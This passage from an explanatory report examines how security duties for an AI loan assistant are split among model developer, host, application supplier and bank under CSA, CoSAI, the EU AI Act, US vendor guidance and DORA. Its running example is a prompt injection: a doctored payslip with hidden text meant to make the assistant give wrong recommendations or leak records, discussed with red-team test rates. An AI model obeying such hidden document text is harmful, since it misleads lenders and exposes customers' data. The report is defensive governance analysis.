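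### The same work in the AI Controls Matrix

Version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix starts from security measures and sets out what each role should do about them. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls, four more than in the previous version, in 18 areas. Separate guidelines cover each of the matrix's five roles: model provider, application provider, cloud provider, AI customer and "orchestrated service provider", the role for connecting platforms.

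One control, AIS-15, addresses prompt injection by calling for mechanisms that let a model clearly distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance asks model developers to mark these boundaries in the model's input. It says application suppliers should label what users type and put it into standard templates (*AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, 2026). Clients, it says, should check the mechanisms through audits or document requests before they adopt a product (*AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, 2026).

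No single party owns this control. Each has a different task, much as CoSAI divides a prompt injection into separate failures. The Alliance's guidelines will be more useful to the bank on its own role, which CoSAI covers only briefly. Under these guidelines, a client should read its vendors' independent assessments for gaps that matter to its own use, and follow up on whether the vendors fixed what auditors found. It should also name separate people inside the organisation for vendor risk, for regulation and for how the AI fits into the business. Naming separate people partly answers another complaint in Security Boulevard, that frameworks treat "the enterprise" as one party even though the engineers who connect an AI system make some of the most important decisions.

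Nobody can fully deliver AIS-15, because a model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, as David C explained. A supplier could put labels around every payslip, mark the control as complete and still have an assistant that obeys hidden text. The matrix is also long, with 247 controls and five roles making 1,235 combinations, though many will not apply to a given buyer. The drafting is careless in places. The Cloud Security Alliance uses "SSRM" for its shared security responsibility model, but then expands it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management". As a result, some of the advice under that heading covers managing suppliers in general, with little on who owns what.

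### The bank's matrix for a doctored payslip

For the payslip with hidden text, the bank's matrix could look like this:

| Layer | Question | Accountable party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Do officers read the payslip before they accept a recommendation? | Bank (lending department) | A sample of decisions, compared with the documents |
| Information | Which records can the assistant's account open? | Bank (security staff) | The account's permissions and the date of their last review |
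| Application | Does the assistant detect hidden text before the model reads it? | Application supplier | Results of tests with doctored payslips |
| Application | Can the lookup tool open another customer's file? | Application supplier | Records of attempts to make it do so |
| Platform | Could the bank's text reach another client of the host? | Host | SOC 2 Type II report, penetration test summary |
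| Model | How often does the model obey text hidden in documents? | Model developer | Red-team results for this kind of attack |
| Model | Is this model good enough for loan documents? | Application supplier | Its comparison of the models it considered |
| All layers | Can a doctored payslip lead to a wrong loan or a leak? | Bank (security staff) | A test of the assembled assistant, with the supplier's help |

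The host can do little to stop the attack, since the hidden text looks like any other traffic. The host's job is to keep the damage from spreading to other clients. The developer can make the attack less likely to work, and the measures in the two application rows, together with the permissions, limit what it can achieve.

The row on hidden text was the hardest to assign. For a finished product, CoSAI makes the client responsible for what users enter and the application developer responsible for documents that the system retrieves. A payslip that an applicant uploads could count as either. The supplier gets the row here because it can build one filter for all its lenders, so that each lender doesn't have to build its own.

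CoSAI has no equivalent of the last row. Suppose the developer finds that its model follows 5% of hidden instructions, the supplier finds that its filter misses 10% of them, and the bank finds that officers accept half of the wrong recommendations that reach them. If these failures are unrelated, multiplying the three rates gives 0.25%, or one successful attack in 400. But wording that escapes the filter may also work unusually well on the model. If the model follows 40% of the instructions that the filter misses, 2% of attacks succeed, which is eight times as many. Each party's figure would still be correct. Only a test of the whole assistant would reveal the difference, so somebody has to be accountable for running one.

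### Whether a written division helps

Both frameworks are voluntary. Vendors, which have an interest in how the work is divided, helped write CoSAI's. Its listed contributors and reviewers include people from Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, and none of the listed affiliations is a bank or a hospital.

The framework isn't obviously lenient towards vendors. CoSAI makes developers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, which vendors could have left to clients if they had wanted to favour themselves more. Their influence, if it shows anywhere, shows in the lack of an outside check on developers' evidence. The framework also doesn't bind any particular vendor to its row. Chuvala wrote an unofficial mapping for Anthropic in June 2026, when CoSAI still listed mappings for individual vendors as future work.

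The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) defends the framework by describing what happens without one. After a leak, the developer blames the configuration, the host blames its client, and the application team blames the model's limits, while nobody has clear authority to contain the damage. In another example, a firm's purchasing agent accepts contract terms without authority. The firm should have decided who is responsible for such a failure before it switched the agent on, not during the legal review.

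CoSAI reports no data on whether organisations with a matrix recover faster. The argument is still good for incidents, because the division doesn't have to be perfect to help. If the assistant starts leaking records at night, the bank needs to know whom to call about switching off the lookup tool. Even a wrong name in the matrix is more useful than an empty cell, because that person can often direct the bank to the right one.

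A wrong name can be worse for prevention than an empty cell, because the bank would notice that nobody was testing for hidden text if the row were blank, but not if it named a supplier that had never agreed to do the test. The bank should therefore treat a row as settled only when the named party has accepted it and handed over the evidence. If the supplier refuses, the bank at least learns before launch that it must do the test itself, pay someone else to do it, or keep applicants' documents away from the assistant.

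## What EU law requires suppliers to tell those who build on them

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each company in the supply chain to give certain information to the companies that build on its work, so a supplier can't always refuse to share it. The Act covers any company that sells an AI system or a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American developer can owe information to a European software firm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's duties in July 2026.

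### The bank's chain under the AI Act

Suppose the bank is in the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

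The application supplier is therefore the provider of the loan assistant, and the bank is its deployer. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many systems. Unless the host sells a model or a system under its own name, it has no title of its own and is one of the "third parties" that supply parts and services.

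The Act places much heavier duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. The supplier must show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The supplier makes this assessment itself, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

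### What the supplier must achieve and what the bank must do

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Its provider must guard against poisoned data, poisoned models, leaks of confidential information and inputs designed to make the model produce errors. A payslip with hidden instructions is such an input, although the Act doesn't mention prompt injection. The supplier therefore has to deal with doctored payslips, even though it can't change the model that reads them.

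Nobody has yet settled what "appropriate" means. European standards bodies are late with the technical standards that were supposed to explain it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's security provisions for both high-risk systems and models.

Article 13 also requires the supplier to give the bank instructions for use that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested the assistant for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that level. Article 26 requires the bank to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the assistant presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

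Neither article expressly requires the bank to test the assistant's permissions or to attack the assembled system, though EU financial rules require more of a bank. If the instructions don't mention permissions, the bank could follow them fully and still leave the assistant's account able to open every customer's file. Whatever the supplier does write in the instructions becomes part of the bank's legal duty. A supplier could write "check every document for hidden text before uploading it" and give the bank a job that the supplier can do far more cheaply. The bank should compare the instructions with its responsibility matrix before it buys.

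A high-risk AI system can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products. If the system falls under that law and meets its conditions, authorities must presume that it meets the Article 15 requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this presumption, and the 2026 amendments added it to the AI Act only to make it easier to find.

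The presumption covers only what is in the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's own signed statement that its product meets the law. A bank that receives this declaration should check whether it covers attacks on the model or only ordinary software flaws. The presumption doesn't cover accuracy or robustness. It may not apply to the loan assistant at all, because the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers products and may not cover software that the bank uses only through a web browser.

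### When a client becomes a provider

A client can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens in three situations:

- The client puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. The bank would do this if it sold the assistant to smaller lenders under its own brand, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- The client substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Letting the assistant reject applicants without a loan officer could qualify.
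- The client gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A lending department that asks a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to rate applicants could turn the bank into a provider.

The Copilot example needs no programming, so it is probably the easiest to repeat by accident. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider wrote in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The bank should check these before letting staff use a general tool on loan applications.

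In all these cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The Act originally required it to supply "necessary information" and reasonably expected technical access, without saying what those included. The amended paragraph 2 lists known limitations and failure modes, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, and targeted technical access, including for testing.

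The access is the most valuable of these to a client, which could otherwise do only black-box testing. But the regulation doesn't define "targeted", which might mean a test account with detailed logs or access closer to the code. The negotiations do little to clarify the term, because the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the closing talks between the EU institutions, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

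The word "known" also limits the duty, because a provider that never tested for a weakness has nothing to report. The new provider would then have to use its technical access to check for the weakness.

The original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense only for the Copilot example, because in the other two situations the system was already high-risk. A bank that turned a general assistant into a credit scorer despite such a notice would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's help.

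### What a developer must already tell the supplier

The application supplier is responsible for the assistant's security, but the developer has much of the information it needs. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to give information to firms that intend to build the model into their systems. The information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. They are entitled to it even without a contract with the developer. The bank has no such right because it only uses a system.

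The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that suppliers must give those who build on their models, and no item on the list concerns security. The list includes the model's tasks, licence, architecture and size, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help developers comply, includes a more detailed voluntary template called the *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes on the form show whether each piece of information is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or firms that build on the model. The form has no field for attack tests, known vulnerabilities or incidents.

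| Information about the model | Authorities | Application supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, and systems it should or should not go into | On request | Yes |
| Types and broad sources of training data, and how the developer cleaned it | On request | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | On request | No |
| Main steps of the training process | On request | No |
| Evidence that a copy of the model is genuine | On request | No |
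| Results of the developer's evaluations | On request, under Article 53 | Not on the form |
| Serious incidents, for the most advanced models | Developer must report them | No specific duty |

A hash can serve as evidence that a copy of a model is genuine. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. A firm that downloads a model needs the hash to check that it has the developer's version, but the form marks this evidence for the authorities only. Developers often publish hashes anyway, and a client that downloads a model should insist on one.

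A supplier worried about poisoned training data could use the form to learn that the developer collected text from the web and how it cleaned that text, but not how it chose its sources.

The Act sets stricter security duties for developers of the most advanced models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". They must test their models by attacking them, and assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires them to protect the model and the machines it runs on, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

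These duties produce the kind of information that Annex XII lacks, but Article 55 does not require developers to share it with clients. If attackers found a way to make a model reveal other users' text and serious harm followed, the developer would have to tell the AI Office without undue delay, but Article 55 would not require it to warn the application supplier. Developers have good reason not to circulate the details of an attack, since those details help other attackers. But a supplier often needs much less, such as a warning to switch off a feature until the developer has fixed the flaw.

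### Asking for more

Annex XII sets only a minimum, and the general standard in Article 53 is more useful to the supplier. A tendency to obey hidden instructions is surely a limitation of the model, and the supplier must know about it to comply with Article 15. The supplier therefore has a good argument for asking, "In your tests, how often did the model follow instructions hidden in an uploaded document?"

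Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the code promise to answer requests for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, though they can still withhold trade secrets. They also promise to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions for ten years.

The 14-day promise applies only if the model's maker has signed up to it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency duties. A supplier that uses a model from Meta or xAI still has its rights under Article 53, but not the 14-day promise.

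If a developer refuses, the supplier can complain directly to the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the supplier must identify itself, show that it builds on the model, and explain which duty the developer broke. The channel opened publicly on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. A complaint is too slow to help with a weakness that attackers are already using, but it may deter a developer from ignoring its smaller customers.

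### The written agreement

Article 25(4) goes further than Article 53. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This includes help with security, because the provider must comply with Article 15.

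The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. Some readers already counted models as "components", so the change mainly stops developers from arguing that models are not covered. The paragraph exempts third parties that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

The rule on open models is hard to reconcile with Article 53, which excuses most developers of open-source models from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. If the application supplier downloads such a model, the developer may owe it no documentation under Article 53, yet the wording of Article 25 requires the two companies to have a written agreement about information and help. The developer may not even know that the supplier exists. Standard terms published with the model might satisfy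 the requirement, but nobody has confirmed this.

Article 25's protection of trade secrets has another drafting problem. It applies to paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 is about manufacturers of products such as medical devices and requires no disclosure. The drafters may have meant paragraph 4. The Act's recitals say suppliers should be able to help without giving up their trade secrets, so a developer can probably refuse to hand over its weights.

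The final text of the 2026 regulation adds breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 to the offences punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

The new entry covers "providers and operators". A developer is a provider, but a host that only rents out machines seems to be neither, because the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. On a literal reading, the host must sign an agreement but faces no fine under this entry if it doesn't.

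The application supplier is at greater risk because the law requires both sides to make an agreement. If the developer won't sign, the supplier also lacks the required agreement. A large supplier can threaten to move to another model, but a small one may have to accept whatever the developer offers and hope that a regulator considers it enough.

### When the duties apply

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
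| Developers' duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, including credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk dates apply to Articles 13, 15, 25 and 26. Most of these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards and many national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, the loan assistant's supplier can therefore rely on Article 53 but not on the written agreement. If the supplier asks a security question, a developer might reply that the supplier has no duties under Article 15 yet. The supplier should then say that it needs the answer to understand the model's limitations, which Article 53 already entitles it to do.

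The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date, so a bank could buy the assistant in 2029 and still get one that the rules don't cover.

This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. Few AI products stay the same for long, but a supplier might delay replacing an old model with one that better resists prompt injection if it feared the replacement would bring the assistant under the Act. The bank should ask when the supplier first sold the product and what has changed since.

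The amended Act directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. The Commission had already said in 2025 that it was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

### How far up the chain the agreement reaches

The application supplier gets the model through the host and may have no contract with the developer, which raises the question of whether the developer must still make an agreement with it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, compares two answers. The developer and the host could each make an agreement with the application supplier and inform it directly, or the developer could inform the host, which would then inform the supplier.

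Schnurr concedes that the wording of Article 25 favours direct flow, since it mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and those that supply its parts, but recommends the link-by-link approach. This would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. In the bank's case, Article 25 would require the host to give information to the application supplier, but would not require the developer to do so.

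The main argument is that a company can't make an agreement with a firm it doesn't know about. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that calls a web search service while running. The search company may not know that a high-risk system uses its results, and the provider may not know in advance which services the agent will call. Contracts already connect the companies that do know each other, and each company usually knows its own suppliers best. Schnurr also fears that direct duties would spread the high-risk rules across ordinary digital services, and that some suppliers would stop serving high-risk uses to avoid them.

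Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg, writes in a personal capacity. A link-by-link rule would not clearly benefit Microsoft, because it would spare the company some duties as a distant supplier but give it more work as a host.

The practical argument is convincing for the search service but much weaker for the model. The application supplier chose the model from the host's catalogue, so it knows which one it uses. Article 53 already requires the developer to inform firms it has no contract with, so direct duties can't be unworkable in principle. Schnurr suggests that the more a supplier's part affects the risks of the whole system, the more questions the supplier should have to answer. The same measure could be used to decide which suppliers have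 to provide information at all. A model shapes nearly everything the loan assistant writes, while a search service may supply one fact among many.

Passing information along the chain also has drawbacks. If the host takes a week to review a security warning and the application supplier takes another, the bank hears about the problem two weeks late. The host may also drop details it thinks don't matter, or have little reason to press a developer on behalf of one small customer. Schnurr acknowledges that unequal power and information limit what contracts can achieve, and that voluntary cooperation may fail during a serious incident, when it is most needed. Reed and colleagues' criteria for assigning responsibility would apply to the developer with or without a contract.

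A developer could meet direct duties without thousands of separate negotiations. Schnurr recommends that suppliers publish general information that isn't sensitive, and a developer could give the rest to every firm that builds on its model under one standard confidentiality agreement. The security information, which the developer has to write only once for all its clients, should include the items Schnurr lists under Article 15: what the developer tested and how, what makes the model perform worse, which vulnerabilities and safeguards it knows of, and when updates are available.

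Questions about one client's set-up are better sent through the contract chain, since the application supplier can answer most of them. The host knows which accounts call the model, so it could send an urgent warning written by the developer to all of them at once, without waiting for each company in the chain to review it.

### Suppliers that rule out high-risk use

A developer could also try to avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk use in its terms. Article 25(2) expressly allows something similar for whole AI systems, but Article 25(4), which covers models and other parts, has no such exception. Schnurr would let suppliers of parts rule out high-risk use too, to protect their freedom to choose their business. The exclusion would not count if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and showed by its behaviour that it knew about the use and accepted it, for example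 by advertising its model to lenders.

That safeguard works when the developer sells directly to the application supplier, but it does little when the developer sells through a host, because Schnurr's direct-contract rule would already have excused the developer. A developer could then earn money from lenders through the host while forbidding credit scoring in its terms and deliberately avoiding finding out who its customers are.

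Some developers may genuinely not want their models to influence decisions about people's loans, and a law that forced them to support such uses would be hard to justify. But a developer that bans these uses should enforce the ban when it learns of a breach, and refuse the revenue. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that it does both before accepting its notice of the ban as a defence.

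The application supplier should read the model's terms before building anything. If the terms forbid credit decisions, the supplier needs another model, because it would otherwise remain responsible for the assistant's security while depending on a company that has refused to help. If the terms allow such decisions, the supplier should tell both the host and the developer in writing what it is building, so that neither can easily claim later that it didn't know.

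## Rules that make the client assess its vendor

Financial supervisors hold the client responsible. A bank may hire other companies to do almost any part of its work, but it still answers to its supervisor for the result. According to Mondaq's *Federal Financial Agencies Shift Third Party Risk Management* (2026), US agencies have long held this position, even when the other company is itself heavily regulated. If the loan assistant leaks customers' records, the bank can't excuse itself by blaming the application supplier.

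The bank can still name the supplier as accountable to it for the lookup tool, but the bank must answer to its supervisor for its lending as a whole, including how it chose and checked the supplier.

Making a bank responsible for assessing its vendors is practical because a supervisor has clear authority over the bank and usually much less over the vendors. It also gives the bank a reason to look for weaknesses that it might otherwise leave to others. But it puts no direct pressure on the vendor. The vendor will respond only if the bank can insist on better security or buy elsewhere, and a small bank often can't do either.

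### From ranking to exit

Third-party risk management is how a firm checks and monitors its suppliers. The main US text on it for banks is the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). (The FDIC insures bank deposits, and the OCC supervises national banks.) The guidance covers every stage of a vendor relationship, from planning through checks before purchase, contract negotiation and monitoring to termination.

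The bank starts by ranking its vendors by risk. A cleaning company that never touches customer data needs little attention, but the loan assistant's supplier needs a lot because its product reads payslips, opens customer records and influences who gets a loan.

Before buying, the bank looks into the vendor's finances, staff, legal compliance, insurance and security record, in as much depth as the risk justifies. This is the time to ask for the evidence in the responsibility matrix, because the bank loses much of its bargaining power once it signs. After signing, it monitors the vendor's test results, incidents and changes of subcontractor.

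The bank also plans how it would manage without the vendor, even though the tool only advises loan officers, because vendors often fail without anyone attacking them. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026), EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. About 29% began with failures at outside providers, while cybersecurity incidents of all kinds made up about 10%.

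If the host goes down for a day, the bank's officers need to be able to assess applications themselves. A bank that has cut its lending staff because the assistant saves time may no longer have enough people to do so.

### The US proposal to replace the 2023 guidance

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed to replace the 2023 guidance. They said people had read it too broadly and treated it as a list of requirements. Banks struggled to work out which of its many considerations mattered for a company that runs their account systems and which mattered for one that maintains their buildings. An article on the legal site Mondaq adds that, in its authors' experience, some regulators expected banks to have dealt with every item.

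The agencies also criticized how the old text ranks vendors. It calls for stricter oversight of any vendor that supports a "critical activity", but supporting one is a poor indicator of how likely the vendor is to cause harm. Some banks also took the text as a reason to avoid newer vendors, because it suggests they may be riskier.

The proposal has four components: identifying and assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their size, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and setting up governance, meaning who in the bank decides and who checks. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two texts in detail. These are the differences that matter most for the loan assistant:

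| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors that need most attention | Those supporting "critical activities" | Those that could cause serious harm, with a material likelihood of doing so |
| List of vendors | Covers all of them | May leave out those that pose limited risk |
| Contracts | Long lists of terms to consider | No terms that apply to all vendors |
| Joint assessments by several banks | Tolerated | Openly accepted |

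Neither text is binding, but the proposal states this more forcefully. The agencies will not act against a bank solely for departing from it, even if an examiner thinks the bank ignored best practice. They can still act if the bank breaks the law, runs its business unsafely or takes on serious risks by managing its vendors badly. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) expects the style of examinations to change more than banks' legal responsibilities.

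The new ranking test makes sense for most vendors, because a bank shouldn't spend weeks on a supplier that could cause great harm in theory but almost certainly won't. For AI, though, the likelihood of harm is often unknown. The loan assistant could clearly expose Social Security numbers, but the bank can't estimate how likely that is without evidence held by the developer and the supplier. A bank that has never tested the assistant with a doctored payslip has no record of failures and could rank it as low-risk in good faith. Reed and colleagues' warning that firms may prefer not to look also applies here.

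The proposal partly guards against this. The agencies warn that if a vendor won't supply information the bank reasonably needs, other sources, such as public documents or feedback from other banks, may not be enough. The safest reading is that a bank with no evidence about an AI product should give the product a higher rank until the bank has some.

### Suppliers behind the supplier

The developer and the host are, in effect, subcontractors of the bank's vendor. Under the proposal, a vendor's use of a subcontractor does not by itself create a relationship between the subcontractor and the bank, and examiners should not presume that the bank will oversee the subcontractor directly. The bank would instead check how well the vendor manages its subcontractors.

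Lawyers disagree about how new this is. The first National Law Review article argues that it could end the spread of checks on vendors' subcontractors. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) finds that the treatment of subcontractors closely follows the 2023 text. Both could be right if examiners had been asking for more than the 2023 text required.

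The bank can reasonably check an ordinary subcontractor through the supplier. This works less well for a model, because the supplier may know little about how the developer trained it. The bank should at least ask the supplier which model it uses, why it chose that model and what it learned from the developer about hidden instructions, but the bank doesn't need to investigate the developer itself.

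The agencies accept that a bank may have too little bargaining power to get everything it asks for from a vendor. The bank can still go ahead if it understands the risks and those that remain are within its own limits, particularly when there are few alternatives. This is realistic, but it lets a powerful vendor refuse to answer and still make the sale.

The agencies propose to put direct pressure on one group of vendors, the core providers that run banks' main systems for accounts and transactions. Community banks depend on a handful of these providers. In a joint statement issued with the proposal, the three bank agencies said they would examine core providers' openness, contract terms and investment in technology. A provider that is slow to report security incidents or charges unjustified exit fees could face more frequent examinations. Mondaq (2026) notes that some core providers might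 count as "institution-affiliated parties", which would expose them to enforcement action. The loan assistant's supplier is probably not a core provider, so the bank would have to rely on its own bargaining power.

The proposal is not yet final, so the 2023 guidance still applies. The public can comment until 16 December, extended from 16 November, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Even a final version could be short-lived, because new agency heads could withdraw it about as easily as the current ones issued it. A bank that reduces its checks on a vendor should write down why, in case a later examiner takes a stricter view.

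### New York adds detail

New York has been moving in the other direction. Its Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and other financial firms, has a binding cybersecurity regulation. On 21 October 2025 it published guidance on what that regulation means for vendors, after finding that some firms had left important security duties to vendors without enough oversight.

According to a summary by lawyers on Mondaq, the Department expects directors and senior officers to understand cybersecurity well enough to "credibly challenge" management's decisions about vendors. It also expects the firm to rank vendors by the data and systems they can reach, and to find out how those vendors manage their own suppliers. The lawyers also advise firms to verify vendors' answers to their questionnaires, for example by asking for the audit report behind a claim to meet a standard.

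The guidance is especially useful on how to leave a vendor. The firm should shut off every account and access key, have the vendor return or destroy the data, and look for connections set up outside the normal process. The bank would need to close the account that the lookup tool uses and find any test connection that an engineer created during installation and forgot. If either stayed open, an attacker could use it long after the bank stopped using the assistant.

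Further guidance in autumn 2026 covers how firms should assess their cyber risks in general. According to National Law Review, the Department wants firms to consider how much they rely on a vendor, what would happen if its service stopped, and how far a failure at a shared vendor could spread. It also recommends that they assess whether AI changes their risks.

A bank that assesses its suppliers one at a time can easily miss the vendors they share. Its loan assistant, fraud checker and customer chatbot might come from three firms that all use the same model on the same host. The bank could rate each one a moderate risk, even though a failure of that model or host could stop all three.

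### The client's duties under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. They must manage their technology risks, test whether they can withstand disruption, and send their supervisor initial, intermediate and final reports on each major incident.

DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and report it to its supervisor every year. Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027* warns that a register which understates a firm's dependencies misleads its supervisor about its risks. A register could easily understate dependencies on AI. If the bank listed the application supplier but not the developer of the underlying model, and other banks did the same, supervisors would underestimate how many banks depend on that developer.

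The duties are heavier if a technology service supports a "critical or important function". For example, the vendor must take part in threat-led penetration testing, in which testers copy the methods of real attackers. A bank that uses the assistant for most of its loans would find it hard to argue that the function is unimportant. DORA also requires the contract to include certain terms.

On 31 July 2026, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI models. The authorities expect financial firms to improve how they prevent and detect attacks. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that the statement creates no new duties for AI companies. It will affect them through their clients, who will ask more questions and want stronger contracts.

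### Direct oversight of critical vendors

DORA also allows the three authorities to directly oversee vendors they designate as critical. A vendor is critical if many financial firms depend on it for essential work and couldn't easily replace it. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began with the firms' own registers, so an incomplete register can also affect which vendors they designate.

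Overseers can request information from a designated vendor, investigate and inspect it, and recommend changes. In some circumstances they can impose fines. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, lists incident reporting, subcontracting and security among the procedures overseers can assess.

The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Bloomberg, Orange and the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

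The list includes no company that specialises in AI models, so Anthropic and OpenAI remain outside direct oversight. It does include Google, which trains Gemini. But the authorities designated Google's cloud business for its importance to finance, so overseers may not examine how Google trains and tests its models.

The gap may not last, because officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said they expected to designate an AI company eventually. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank, who expects one on the list "sooner rather than later". Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining but gave no timetable. The European Commission is due to ask the authorities in 2027 for advice on the designation criteria.

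Britain has a similar scheme that covers nine companies. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026) reports that the first four were cloud and technology companies, and the five added later include BlackRock and Bloomberg. British regulators oversee only those of these companies' services that matter to the whole financial system.

Direct oversight suits weaknesses that many clients share, like the one in the 500-client example, because an overseer can demand the developer's records on behalf of them all. It can't show the bank whether the lookup tool's account has access to too many files. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) stresses that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their vendors. In the bank's chain, the host may well be on the list already, and the developer might join it. The application supplier probably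 never will unless much of the industry comes to depend on it, so the bank will have to keep checking that supplier.

### Few people, many vendors

All these rules depend on the client having people to do the checking. ABA Banking Journal's *Third-party risk management teams remain small while vendor use grows* (2026) reports a survey of financial institutions by Ncontracts, a company that sells compliance software. Of these institutions, 63% had only one or two employees dedicated to vendor risk, another 13% had none, and 53% managed at least 300 vendors. If the same institutions answered both questions, at least 29% had 300 or more vendors and no more than two dedicated staff (63% + 13% + 53% − 100%).

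Suppose one employee has 1,700 working hours a year to assess 300 vendors. An equal split gives each vendor less than six hours, barely enough to read an audit report and ask about it. If the employee instead spends two hours on each of 285 low-risk vendors, 1,130 hours remain for the other 15, or about 75 hours each. Ranking vendors by risk makes the job possible, which is a good argument for the US agencies' attempt to get banks to do more ranking.

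But the bank has to rank the right vendors highly, and 72% of the institutions were only partly aware of which vendors used AI. A low-ranked company that stores documents for the bank might add an AI feature that reads every file, and the bank wouldn't know to give it more attention. No institution was "extremely confident" about managing AI risks, and the largest were the least confident.

Ncontracts benefits if banks believe their vendor-risk teams need help, so there is reason to be careful with the answers about confidence, which are subjective. The staffing figures are more reliable. Even if they exaggerate the problem, 75 hours of a compliance specialist's time cannot replace the work of someone who knows how to attack an AI system.

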